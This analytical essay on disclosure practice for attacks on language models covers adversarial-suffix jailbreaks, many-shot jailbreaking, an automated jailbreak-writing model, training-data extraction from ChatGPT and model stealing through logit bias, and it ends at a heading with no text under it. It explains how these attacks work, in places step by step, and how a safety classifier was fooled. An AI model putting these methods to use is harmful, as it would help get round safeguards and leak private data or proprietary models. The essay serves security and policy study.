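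### A few days' notice

According to the paper, the authors shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so these companies had only a few days' notice. The authors described this under the heading "Responsible Disclosure". In the security community's terms, it was closer to full disclosure with a short warning, since they did not wait for a fix and doubted that a complete one was possible.

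The researchers released the search code, some working suffixes, and AdvBench, a test set of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful statements. Metz reported that they held back other suffixes to limit misuse. Withholding them gave little protection, because anyone who could run the code on an open model could produce more.

On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues defended publishing the research in full. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any dedicated team that wanted harmful output could have discovered them. Handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so they expected the additional harm to be small for the time being. They thought the danger would grow as companies built systems in which a model reads web pages and acts without supervision. According to the slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou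 and colleagues, they released the code and examples mainly to raise awareness of this danger before companies rushed into building such systems.

The companies responded politely and vaguely. Anthropic told Metz it was researching ways to stop such attacks and had more work to do. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important guardrails into its Bard chatbot and would keep improving them.

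### The companies blocked strings, not the method

On the day of publication, Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, tried one of the published suffixes on ChatGPT and found that it worked as described. Mashable could not confirm the result in its own tests on ChatGPT. Both accounts may be accurate, since Willison used his own software and the paper had warned that a model reached through OpenAI's API might behave a little differently from the public website. OpenAI may also have blocked the suffix between the two tests.

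The companies blocked the published examples, as Wired's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* (2023) reported the following week. The article also included Kolter's claim that he had thousands of other strings that worked. In December, Kolter said he believed the companies had filtered out only the exact string printed in a news article, probably because so many readers were trying it. Such a filter is easy to add, but it fails when an attacker runs the search again and gets a different string.

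Kolter demonstrated this during the talk by using a suffix to make GPT-3.5 explain how to hotwire a car. He had warned the audience that it worked about half the time, but it worked on the first attempt. The authors had warned OpenAI more than four months earlier, so a conventional 90-day embargo would have ended with the flaw still unfixed.

OpenAI may have tried something broader in between. Kolter recalled that about two months before the talk, his attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would start to answer and then withdraw what it had written. This behaviour later disappeared. He guessed that OpenAI had added a model to check the output and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he could not confirm this. If he was right, OpenAI decided that the disruption to users outweighed the harm the check prevented.

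Safety classifiers can have the same weakness as the models they protect. Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier with public weights, in December 2023. Kolter's group ran the search on it the same day. They found text that made it label harmful requests as safe. Meta replied that it had not designed Llama Guard to withstand such attacks.

The 2023 success rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. Developers have since replaced all five closed models in the table, and an attacker may now have to get past a separate classifier with secret weights as well as the model. Kolter acknowledged that combined defences are much harder to break when the attacker cannot inspect them. But Zou and colleagues pointed out that detectors had failed to stop similar attacks on image classifiers, because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025),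 in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argued that progress had been slow even on simple problems and that language models had made the situation worse. None of these general judgements about defence tested the 2023 search against the safeguards of 2025 and 2026, so it remains uncertain how often the search would still succeed.

### Would attackers have found it anyway?

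The claim that a dedicated team would have discovered the method is plausible, because the search closely resembles AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. The main difference is that AutoPrompt looks for a better replacement at one chosen position in the text at each step, whereas the new search considers every position.

But this small change had a large effect. The new method made Llama 2 repeat specific harmful statements in 57 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for AutoPrompt. Earlier researchers, two of whom later joined the 2023 paper, had failed to build a reliable automatic attack on chatbots, and the paper discusses why nobody had managed it before. Skilled researchers would probably have found the method fairly soon, but many people who could run the published code could not have invented it.

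In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, and who therefore gain the most from its publication. Releasing code brings less skilled people into this zone. By this reasoning, Zou and colleagues' argument that a dedicated team could eventually discover the techniques covers only the most capable attackers, who least needed their help.

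Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a related argument, that researchers may as well publish because another group soon will. If every group reasons this way, nobody holds anything back. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" relied on a slightly different argument, about what attackers could discover for themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this matters. However, their objection could also be raised against the paper's observation that other jailbreaks were already circulating. Almost any new attack adds little to what is already available, so a field that accepted this reason every time could add a great deal in total.

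### What defenders gained

Businesses building products on open models and university researchers trying to develop protections could also use the code to check whether a proposed defence worked, as Kolter's group did with Llama Guard. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues credit their paper with setting off a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaking and defence.

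*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post by Rando presented at ICLR, complains that jailbreaking has become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures on which research groups spent years competing for higher scores. Rando wants researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead. The 2023 paper does well by this standard, since it introduced an automated attack that transferred between models. Researchers who publish yet another variation on a known attack cannot claim the same benefit for defenders.

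### Security by obscurity

Security researchers have long objected to keeping flaws secret. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace this objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in his 1883 writing on military ciphers that a communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security by obscurity, a defence that depends on the enemy's ignorance, can fail as soon as someone learns the secret. Hall and colleagues add that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack a researcher describes, so hiding the attack does not remove the danger.

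The models of 2023 were vulnerable before anyone published an adversarial suffix, so a company that considered its chatbot safe because no suffix had appeared was mistaken. Publication also made it harder for companies to present refusal training as a dependable safeguard.

But Kerckhoffs was giving advice to designers. If someone breaks a cipher, its users can move to a stronger one that remains secure even when its design is public. Chatbot users had no such alternative, because nobody knew how to build a language model that reliably resisted these attacks. Hall and colleagues also accept that secrecy can make an attacker's work harder, but they oppose relying on it as the main protection. They report that the security community usually prefers coordinated disclosure and expects an attack paper to offer some insight or mitigation as well as the attack. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports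 publishing the finding eventually, but is a weak argument for releasing working code after a few days' notice.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an earlier dispute over publication. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers released similar models, often borrowing arguments from software security that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

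Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments rest on facts particular to software. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. Publication then tends to help defenders more than attackers. When no good fix exists, it can help attackers more. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple and complete fix short of giving up the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

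Their paper is about people using AI to harm others, for example by faking a chief executive's voice on the phone, so applying it to flaws in AI systems, such as jailbreaks, extends their argument. One difference between the two cases favours publishing jailbreaks, because a company can change a hosted chatbot for all its users at once, while society cannot easily stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

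Even so, the 2023 jailbreak does badly on their central test, which is whether a superficial change could remove a weakness or whether it lies in the fundamentals of the system. Zou and colleagues themselves doubted that developers could ever fully fix it, and suggested that it might be inherent in deep learning, the method used to build all these models. A fix was even less likely for the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

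Kolter's talk contains a good reply to this objection. Defenders can use the information even if developers cannot patch the model. A company that knows about the attack can decide not to let a model with access to customers' accounts read emails from strangers. Kolter thought the attacks did little harm in ordinary chatbots but could cause serious trouble in systems that act on untrusted text. Warning people before such systems became common was therefore useful even without a fix.

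However, this reply justifies publishing the result more than the code. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI assistant needs to know that the attack exists and how often it works, but does not need to run it. The code mainly served people testing defences, and the authors could have given it to them on request. Withholding it would have slowed down less skilled attackers, although skilled ones could have rebuilt the program from the paper's description.

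The limited harm in 2023 also supports the decision to publish. Much of what a jailbroken chatbot provided was already on the internet, and Kolter admitted that he had no idea whether the hotwiring instructions were correct. But researchers cannot take back a published method, and Zou and colleagues expected models to become more dangerous to misuse. Publishing was therefore a bet that defences, helped by open research, would improve at least as fast as the models' capacity for harm.

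On balance, the researchers had good reason to publish the finding. The short notice they gave the companies is harder to defend, because waiting a few more weeks would have done the researchers little harm unless another group had published first. The companies would have had time to test filters before working suffixes began to circulate. Still, judging by what Kolter believed the companies had done by December, they might not have done much with the extra time.

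### Many-shot jailbreaking: warning competitors first

In April 2024 Anthropic faced a similar decision about a technique that worked on its own models and those of its competitors. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that the technique exploits the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. This was about the length of a long essay at the start of 2023, but was far larger by the following year. An attacker could now fill a prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour, which the model tended to imitate.

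*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that the attack became steadily more effective as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. With 256 examples, it succeeded about 75 per cent of the time for deception and 40 per cent for violent or hateful replies, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*.

Anthropic briefed other AI developers before it published, and introduced mitigations on its own systems. DailyAI reports that training the model to recognise and refuse these prompts only delayed the jailbreak, because an attacker could still succeed with a longer prompt. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better. In a statement quoted by DIGIT, Anthropic said that this had cut the success rate from 61 to 2 per cent in one case, though variations might still evade detection.

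If those rates applied independently to each attempt, an attacker would have needed three attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success before the mitigation and 114 after it. In practice, some requests might never succeed and others might succeed easily, but the attack had clearly become harder.

Anthropic's decision fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument better than the 2023 release does, because a partial defence existed when Anthropic published and other companies could add something similar to their hosted models. Unlike most finders, Anthropic could also test a defence on its own systems before publishing. University researchers who break a closed chatbot can only suggest a filter to the company that runs it.

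Advance notice was especially important here because Anthropic could not describe the attack without revealing most of how to do it. The 2023 search requires code, an open model and a suitable computer, whereas anyone who understands many-shot jailbreaking can try it by typing. Withholding the example prompts would therefore have protected very little. The many-shot jailbreaking paper later appeared at NeurIPS, whose checklist would not have required advance notice.

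### ADVERSA: withholding the prompts but telling nobody

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, made nearly the opposite choice in *ADVERSA*, training an open model to write jailbreak attempts and adapt them over a conversation. General-purpose models were unsuitable because they often refuse such work, and GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to write attacks. The training data included AdvBench, the test set from the 2023 paper, so a resource for measuring safety also helped to build an attacker.

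The attacking model tried five harmful goals against each of three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten rounds per conversation. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times with its opening message. In those four, it presented harmful requests as legitimate work, such as academic research or security training, instead of using computer-generated suffixes. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that one conversation for each goal and model is far too few to rank the models, but the results show that familiar kinds of deception still sometimes worked on recent models.

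Owiredu-Ashley did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publishing, reasoning that he had found no new technical vulnerability because earlier papers had already described these ways of framing a request. He still withheld the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five goals, because the exact wording could help people with harmful intentions and would add little for researchers. Researchers can ask him for the withheld material. He released the evaluation code and, according to the paper, the attacking model.

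These decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording is useful enough to an attacker to justify secrecy, it is also useful to the developers, who could train a classifier on it. The general method may be old, but the developers could not know which versions worked on their current models. Releasing the attacking model also weakens the protection from withholding the prompts, much as releasing the search code did in 2023, although running a model of that size takes expensive hardware.

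His position on notification has some merit. Companies receive many reports of jailbreaks, and another example of a well-known trick may not lead to any change. Under USENIX Security's 2026 rules, he would still have been expected to notify the companies or justify the delay, but no such rule applies to a preprint. He had already decided that the prompts were too useful to attackers to publish, and he could easily have sent them privately to the three companies.

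## Training-data extraction and model stealing: flaws reported to companies before publication

About a month after the automated jailbreak paper came out in 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. They waited 90 days before publishing. Eight of the ten researchers later worked on a second project, which used ordinary paid queries to work out part of the internal structure of OpenAI's models. They again told the companies about three months before publishing. Both papers later appeared at machine-learning conferences rather than security conferences.

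### What came out of ChatGPT

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and in doing so it memorises some of its training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began by measuring this in nine models whose weights and training data were both public. They prompted each model with random snippets from Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). Between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of the tokens were in passages copied from the training data.

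The same method found that only 0.02 per cent of the output from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model tested, was copied. This made ChatGPT seem much safer. The figure was at least 0.85 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained to hold conversations. Either the chat model had memorised far less, or its additional training kept it from reproducing the memorised text.

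The researchers found a way to extract training data by accident, when one of them noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt repeated the same word. When they asked it to keep repeating a single word, it did so several hundred times, then wrote something unrelated. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. ChatGPT copied training data about 150 times as often as it had with the Wikipedia snippets. The researchers suspect that long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model ignores the earlier text and starts afresh.

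With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, and they raised that count to 27,171 in the final version of the paper. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained some that the model had memorised. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte of text, though this assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at a similar rate to a much smaller open model.

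### Checking that the text was real

A chatbot can easily invent a convincing email signature, so the researchers had to show that the passages were genuine. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, they combined four public collections of text that other developers had used to train language models, about nine terabytes in all, and built an index to search them quickly.

They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, matched exactly. To choose this threshold, they looked for overlaps between a large training collection and news articles written after it. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run of more than 25 tokens, and doubled that number to be safe.

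This method undercounts memorised text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in their own collection. The method also cannot confirm that a model has memorised a document that was never public. The study is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT leaked a lot of web text, but it does not show whether the model also leaked licensed or confidential material.

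### Ninety days for OpenAI

The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* gives a timeline of the disclosure. The researchers first saw the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 and discovered on 31 July that the output matched known training text. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day wait for which they cited Project Zero's disclosure policy. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models in the study.

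OpenAI heard about the leak a month after the authors understood it. USENIX Security's later rule would have required the authors to justify that delay.

The embargo did not keep everything secret. In early August, several other researchers independently noticed that repeated words made ChatGPT behave strangely, and at least one posted about it publicly. They did not realise that some of the output was training data, but an attacker could have worked that out at any time in the following months. Still, the researchers who found the leak guessed that people had used ChatGPT for over a billion hours without anyone else reporting it, which suggests that waiting 90 days to publish was a reasonable risk.

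By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had blocked at least the simplest form of the attack. When the news site 404 Media tried it for the article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. This is a better result than in the jailbreak case, where a suffix still worked on the day it was published.

The protection may not have covered every product built on the model. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes some success with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *ChatGPT leaking data*, a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, claims that the attack sometimes worked on ChatGPT itself in December, citing text about the conflict in the Middle East as an example. Both are weak evidence. A chatbot can write about the news without copying anything, so a tester has to match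 the output to an earlier source, as Nasr and colleagues did.

### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

The blog post distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses it. Its example is a website that inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command. A malicious visitor can type an instruction that deletes a table of records. The owner can stop this exploit by blocking any message that contains the instruction, but other harmful instructions will get through until a programmer rewrites the code that builds the command.

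In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was a request to repeat a word endlessly. The underlying vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training text and that a user could make it abandon its usual conversational behaviour. OpenAI could easily train the model to refuse such requests, or filter them out, but neither measure would remove the memorised text from the model.

A website's programmer knows how to repair its code, but AI developers have no comparable remedy for memorisation. They can remove duplicate documents before training, since models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data. But Nasr and colleagues could extract only slightly less text in total from open models trained on deduplicated data. Removing duplicates would also mean training a new model.

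One of their experiments shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a fix. They gave the chat model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. It did so for only 3.5 per cent of the passages, although it had already produced all of them in response to repeated words. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75 per cent of the same passages.

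A company that ran this common test only on the chat model would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised very little. The authors therefore recommend also testing the base model, the version before a developer trains it to converse. OpenAI had not released that version, so outsiders could check whether a particular attack still worked but not how much memorised text remained.

### A second way to reach the memorised text

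The final version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), contains another attack that extracted the same kind of text. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Nasr, Rando and colleagues supplied 1,000 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue a piece of text instead of answering as a chatbot.

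The extra training cost about $3. When the examples were passages from the first attack, it raised the share of the model's responses to random Wikipedia snippets that contained memorised text from 0.3 per cent to 23.7 per cent. Training on ordinary documents from a public collection raised it to 10.2 per cent. The method also worked on GPT-4, which had resisted the repeated-word attack.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular documents. When they supplied the opening of an excerpt from a published book, the model continued it exactly for at least 50 tokens in about 4 per cent of cases. This makes fine-tuning more useful to someone who wants a specific text than the repeated-word attack, which did not let the attacker choose what came out.

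The researchers report that OpenAI had patched the original attack, but that the general problem of models breaking off from repetitive tasks remained. They thought the fine-tuning attack would be harder to stop without major changes to the service. A filter can reject the strange requests used in the original attack, but the fine-tuning attack teaches a model to complete text, which is a normal use of fine-tuning.

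In 2023 the researchers believed that the repeated-word attack worked on no commercial model except ChatGPT. They later tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stopped repeating the word in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts and reproduced text from 23 training documents. The leak was small compared with ChatGPT's, but it shows that a flaw that seems limited to one company's models can appear in a competitor's later model.

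The results show that the first patch was narrow, but they are poor evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026 because both attacks date from late 2023 and early 2024.

### Why output scores reveal a model's size

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sought information about the model itself. At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. Larger models usually have a larger hidden dimension. The model's last layer turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For example, the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA series has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

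The scores reveal the hidden dimension because the model calculates so many of them from so few numbers. Imagine a tiny model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Call its two hidden numbers *a* and *b*, and suppose that the last layer calculates the four scores as *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An outsider sees only the scores. If three prompts produce the hidden numbers (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5), the outsider sees this:

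| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row is twice the first row plus the second. The outsider could build the row for any other prompt by adding multiples of the first two rows, because each row is computed from only two hidden numbers. With a hidden dimension of 3, a third row would normally add new information, but a fourth would not. An attacker therefore finds the hidden dimension by sending prompts until new rows add no information, then counting the independent rows. In mathematical terms, the table of scores is the product of the hidden numbers and the last layer's weights, so its rank cannot exceed the hidden dimension.

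Real models round their numbers, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The researchers instead measured how much each successive independent direction contributed to the scores and looked for the point where the contribution suddenly fell. For five of six open models, the resulting count was correct or off by one.

The scores also reveal most of the information about the last layer's weights, but not their exact values. The outsider in the example cannot tell whether the hidden numbers are *a* and *b* or, say, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because a last layer with different weights could turn the second pair into the same scores.

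### Getting the scores from OpenAI

No commercial service known to the researchers displayed every score. OpenAI showed customers the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, which reveal the differences between those tokens' scores. A separate setting, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, for example to keep the output to a required format.

An attacker could combine these two functions to recover the remaining tokens' scores. They could raise the scores of four unlikely tokens until those tokens entered the top five, compare them with the token that was normally first, subtract the amount added, and repeat with four more. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries per prompt, although an attacker who only wants the hidden dimension can use a smaller set of tokens.

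Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

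OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. The last column gives estimated costs for three models because the researchers chose not to extract those models' layers, to protect the weights.

The authors saw no practical consequence of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. But the attack worked on commercial products, while previous attacks that recovered exact weights had worked only on much smaller and simpler networks.

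### Permission first, and a number kept secret

The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. They tested only OpenAI's models because they had no advance permission to test any other company's production models. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, the two main companies affected. Researchers without such connections might have found permission harder to get.

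The researchers later devised a way to identify another design detail from the same scores, but they could not try it on GPT-3.5 because the scores had been deleted.

The basic idea behind *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) dates to 2020, according to the team's blog post of the same title. The team realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services and built a working attack in November. In December they notified every company whose service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several whose services were not, in case a variation worked there. Google changed its service after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team published later that month.

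They withheld the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request but published those of the three older models, which OpenAI had since retired.

The secret lasted only days or weeks. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same flaw independently, and the same month they published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Outsiders cannot check how close this estimate is, because OpenAI confirmed its figure only in private. But Carlini and colleagues were right that others could easily find such a simple attack, and a much longer embargo would probably have failed.

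### What OpenAI and Google changed

Both companies limited customers' ability to use logit bias and see log probabilities in the same query, though customers could still use each separately. The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a different token comes first and infer the scores from the bias needed.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that the attack costs ten times as much without the two functions as with them. At that ratio, finding the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo without them would have cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version, instead of $200 or $800. A rival AI company could easily pay that, though it might discourage a student.

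The companies could have stopped the attack by removing logit bias altogether, but customers who relied on the setting would have lost it. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable because its service did not offer logit bias. The paper also suggests adding random noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or padding the last layer so the model appears larger than it is.

Finlayson and colleagues questioned whether companies should close this route, because each model's scores form a pattern that identifies it. Customers can use that pattern to detect when a company has replaced or updated a model without telling them. The objection is reasonable, because a model's size is mainly a commercial secret, while customers have an interest in knowing which model they are paying for. It is a much weaker argument against fixing ChatGPT's leak, which exposed the personal details of people who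 may never have used the product.

None of these studies repeated the model-stealing attack after the companies had restricted their services, so the higher cost is the authors' calculation and has not been tested against the new defences. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined a different leak and found that a model's top 20 output scores, an amount that ordinary services may show, still carried information about features of the input that the user had not asked about. A classifier trained on as few as 100 examples could predict some of these features better than chance. This supports the warning by Carlini and colleagues that companies would find it hard to hide everything the scores reveal, but it does not show that the 2024 restrictions have failed.

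### Why the two fixes differ

Neither fix removed the underlying cause. GPT-3.5 still calculated its many token scores from a much shorter list of hidden numbers, and ChatGPT still contained memorised text. A company can restrict or remove token scores and still sell a chatbot, because most people never look at them. But it cannot stop the model from producing text, which is where memorised passages appear.

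OpenAI could therefore block the known method of finding the hidden dimension by changing two settings, and could have blocked it more firmly by removing one. To protect the training data, it would have to anticipate every kind of prompt and every use of fine-tuning that might make the model reproduce memorised passages.

A 90-day embargo suits an interface change, since the company can decide what to restrict, warn its customers and make the change within that time. For memorised text, 90 days was enough to block one exploit, and waiting longer would have achieved little unless OpenAI was about to replace the model. When the embargo ended, Nasr and colleagues said it was "now safe to share this finding". That was fair for the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, but not for the memorised text, which they extracted again by fine-tuning.

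### The authors chose to wait

Carlini and colleagues published their model-stealing paper at ICML in 2024. It won a best-paper award, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. The training-data paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, more than a year after its first version went online.

In both cases, the embargo ended when the researchers posted the work themselves, months before the conference, so neither conference caused the waiting period. Carlini and colleagues used ICML's required impact statement to explain whom they had warned and why they were publishing, although the conference's standard sentence would have been enough.

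A security conference would not necessarily have made Carlini and colleagues wait 90 days either, since USENIX Security sets no minimum embargo. They borrowed the 90-day deadline from Project Zero but did not treat it as strictly. They wrote that they had worked with the affected companies to make sure mitigations were in place before publication. Both companies acted at about the 90-day mark, so the researchers never had to decide whether to publish an attack that still worked.

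## The DEF CON red-teaming events of 2023 and 2024

Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before they attacked its models. In August 2023, eight companies gave similar permission to anyone who queued for the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, the hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and companies usually pay people to do it in private. A year later, AI Village, one of the challenge's organisers, hosted another event with a single open model and asked participants for reports that a developer could act on.

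### Fifty minutes at a borrowed laptop

AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists that meets at DEF CON. It ran the 2023 event with SeedAI, a non-profit that promotes access to AI, and Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI products. The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

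The US National Science Foundation supported the event, and the organisers based the tasks on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office's director spent an hour there trying the tasks and talking to students.

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible. One task was to extract a credit card number that the organisers had hidden in the model's instructions. Others were to make the model invent an American law, get a sum wrong, or claim that one group of people was worth less than another. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

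Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. The testers included 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states, because the organisers wanted people from outside the usual hacker crowd.

### What the success rates measure

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show how many conversations each task attracted. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates from the organisers' later report on their findings. For six of the tasks, the figures were:

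| Task: make the model... | Conversations | Share of submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| do mathematics incorrectly | 1,668 | 76% |
| describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| give false information about American law | 435 | 45% |
| treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| assert that some people are less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

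More than half of the submissions succeeded in the tasks that involved getting the model to reveal a credit card number or grant administrator rights on a fictitious company's network.

Participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only 6,384 of their conversations, a little over a third, so the rates do not measure how often chatbots make these mistakes. The organisers counted 2,702 of those as successful, which is 42 per cent of submissions but 15 per cent of all conversations. (The slides give the share of submissions as 45.39 per cent, which does not match the counts beside it, and ITPro Today treats 2,702 as the total number of submissions.) The ranking of the tasks is more informative than any single percentage, and it suggests that participants found it much easier to make the models state falsehoods than endorse cruelty.

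Well-known tricks did poorly. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots also mostly resisted familiar role-play prompts, such as requests to act as a kindly grandmother. But OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) includes the report's own summary, which lists role-play among the successful strategies. Both accounts may be right if developers had trained their models to refuse the famous scripts but not new ones.

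Building a false claim into an ordinary question was especially effective. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot said the country had large reserves of high-quality ore. A user with a mistaken belief could cause the same failure without meaning to. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

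Her conclusion is sensible, but it shows how little the event resembled a search for security flaws. If a chatbot invents a mountain range, there is no attack to keep secret and so no obvious reason for an embargo. A leaked credit card number is much closer to a conventional vulnerability, but at the event, both counted as completed tasks.

### Eight months to a report without company names

In August 2023 the organisers announced that researchers who wanted to write papers would get a cleaned version of the data in September, that a report on the findings would follow in February 2024, and that the full dataset would become public in August 2024. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 29 August 2023) reported that the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus were getting the results much sooner.

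The findings appeared in early April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. That was well over twice the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI in autumn 2023. The organisers needed some of the time to clean and analyse 164,208 messages, and they had no urgent reason to warn the public about arithmetic errors. But in practice the delay had the effect of a long embargo, except that the companies had no deadline for repairs.

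Five people from Humane Intelligence, AI Village, Google and Cohere wrote the report. They describe their analysis as independent, although two of these organisations had models in the contest, and they sent the report to all their partners for review before publishing it. They had no labels showing which company's model had produced each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete products with extra layers of protection.

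The absence of labels probably helped persuade competitors to take part in a public contest. It also meant that the event produced statistics about chatbots in general rather than an advisory about a named product. Readers could not tell whose model had leaked the credit card number, so they could not ask that company what it had done or test its next model for the same fault.

What the companies did with the results is therefore largely unknown. The summary and findings reprinted by OODA Loop suggest that vendors could use the conversations as a benchmark, for example to measure how often a model refuses a request, but list no changes that any company had made. In an email quoted by ITPro Today, Cem Anil of Anthropic said that such events could help researchers prepare for a time when vulnerabilities have much more serious consequences. Companies may have made repairs without announcing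 them, but the event gave outsiders no way to check.

### An open model with a deliberately weak description

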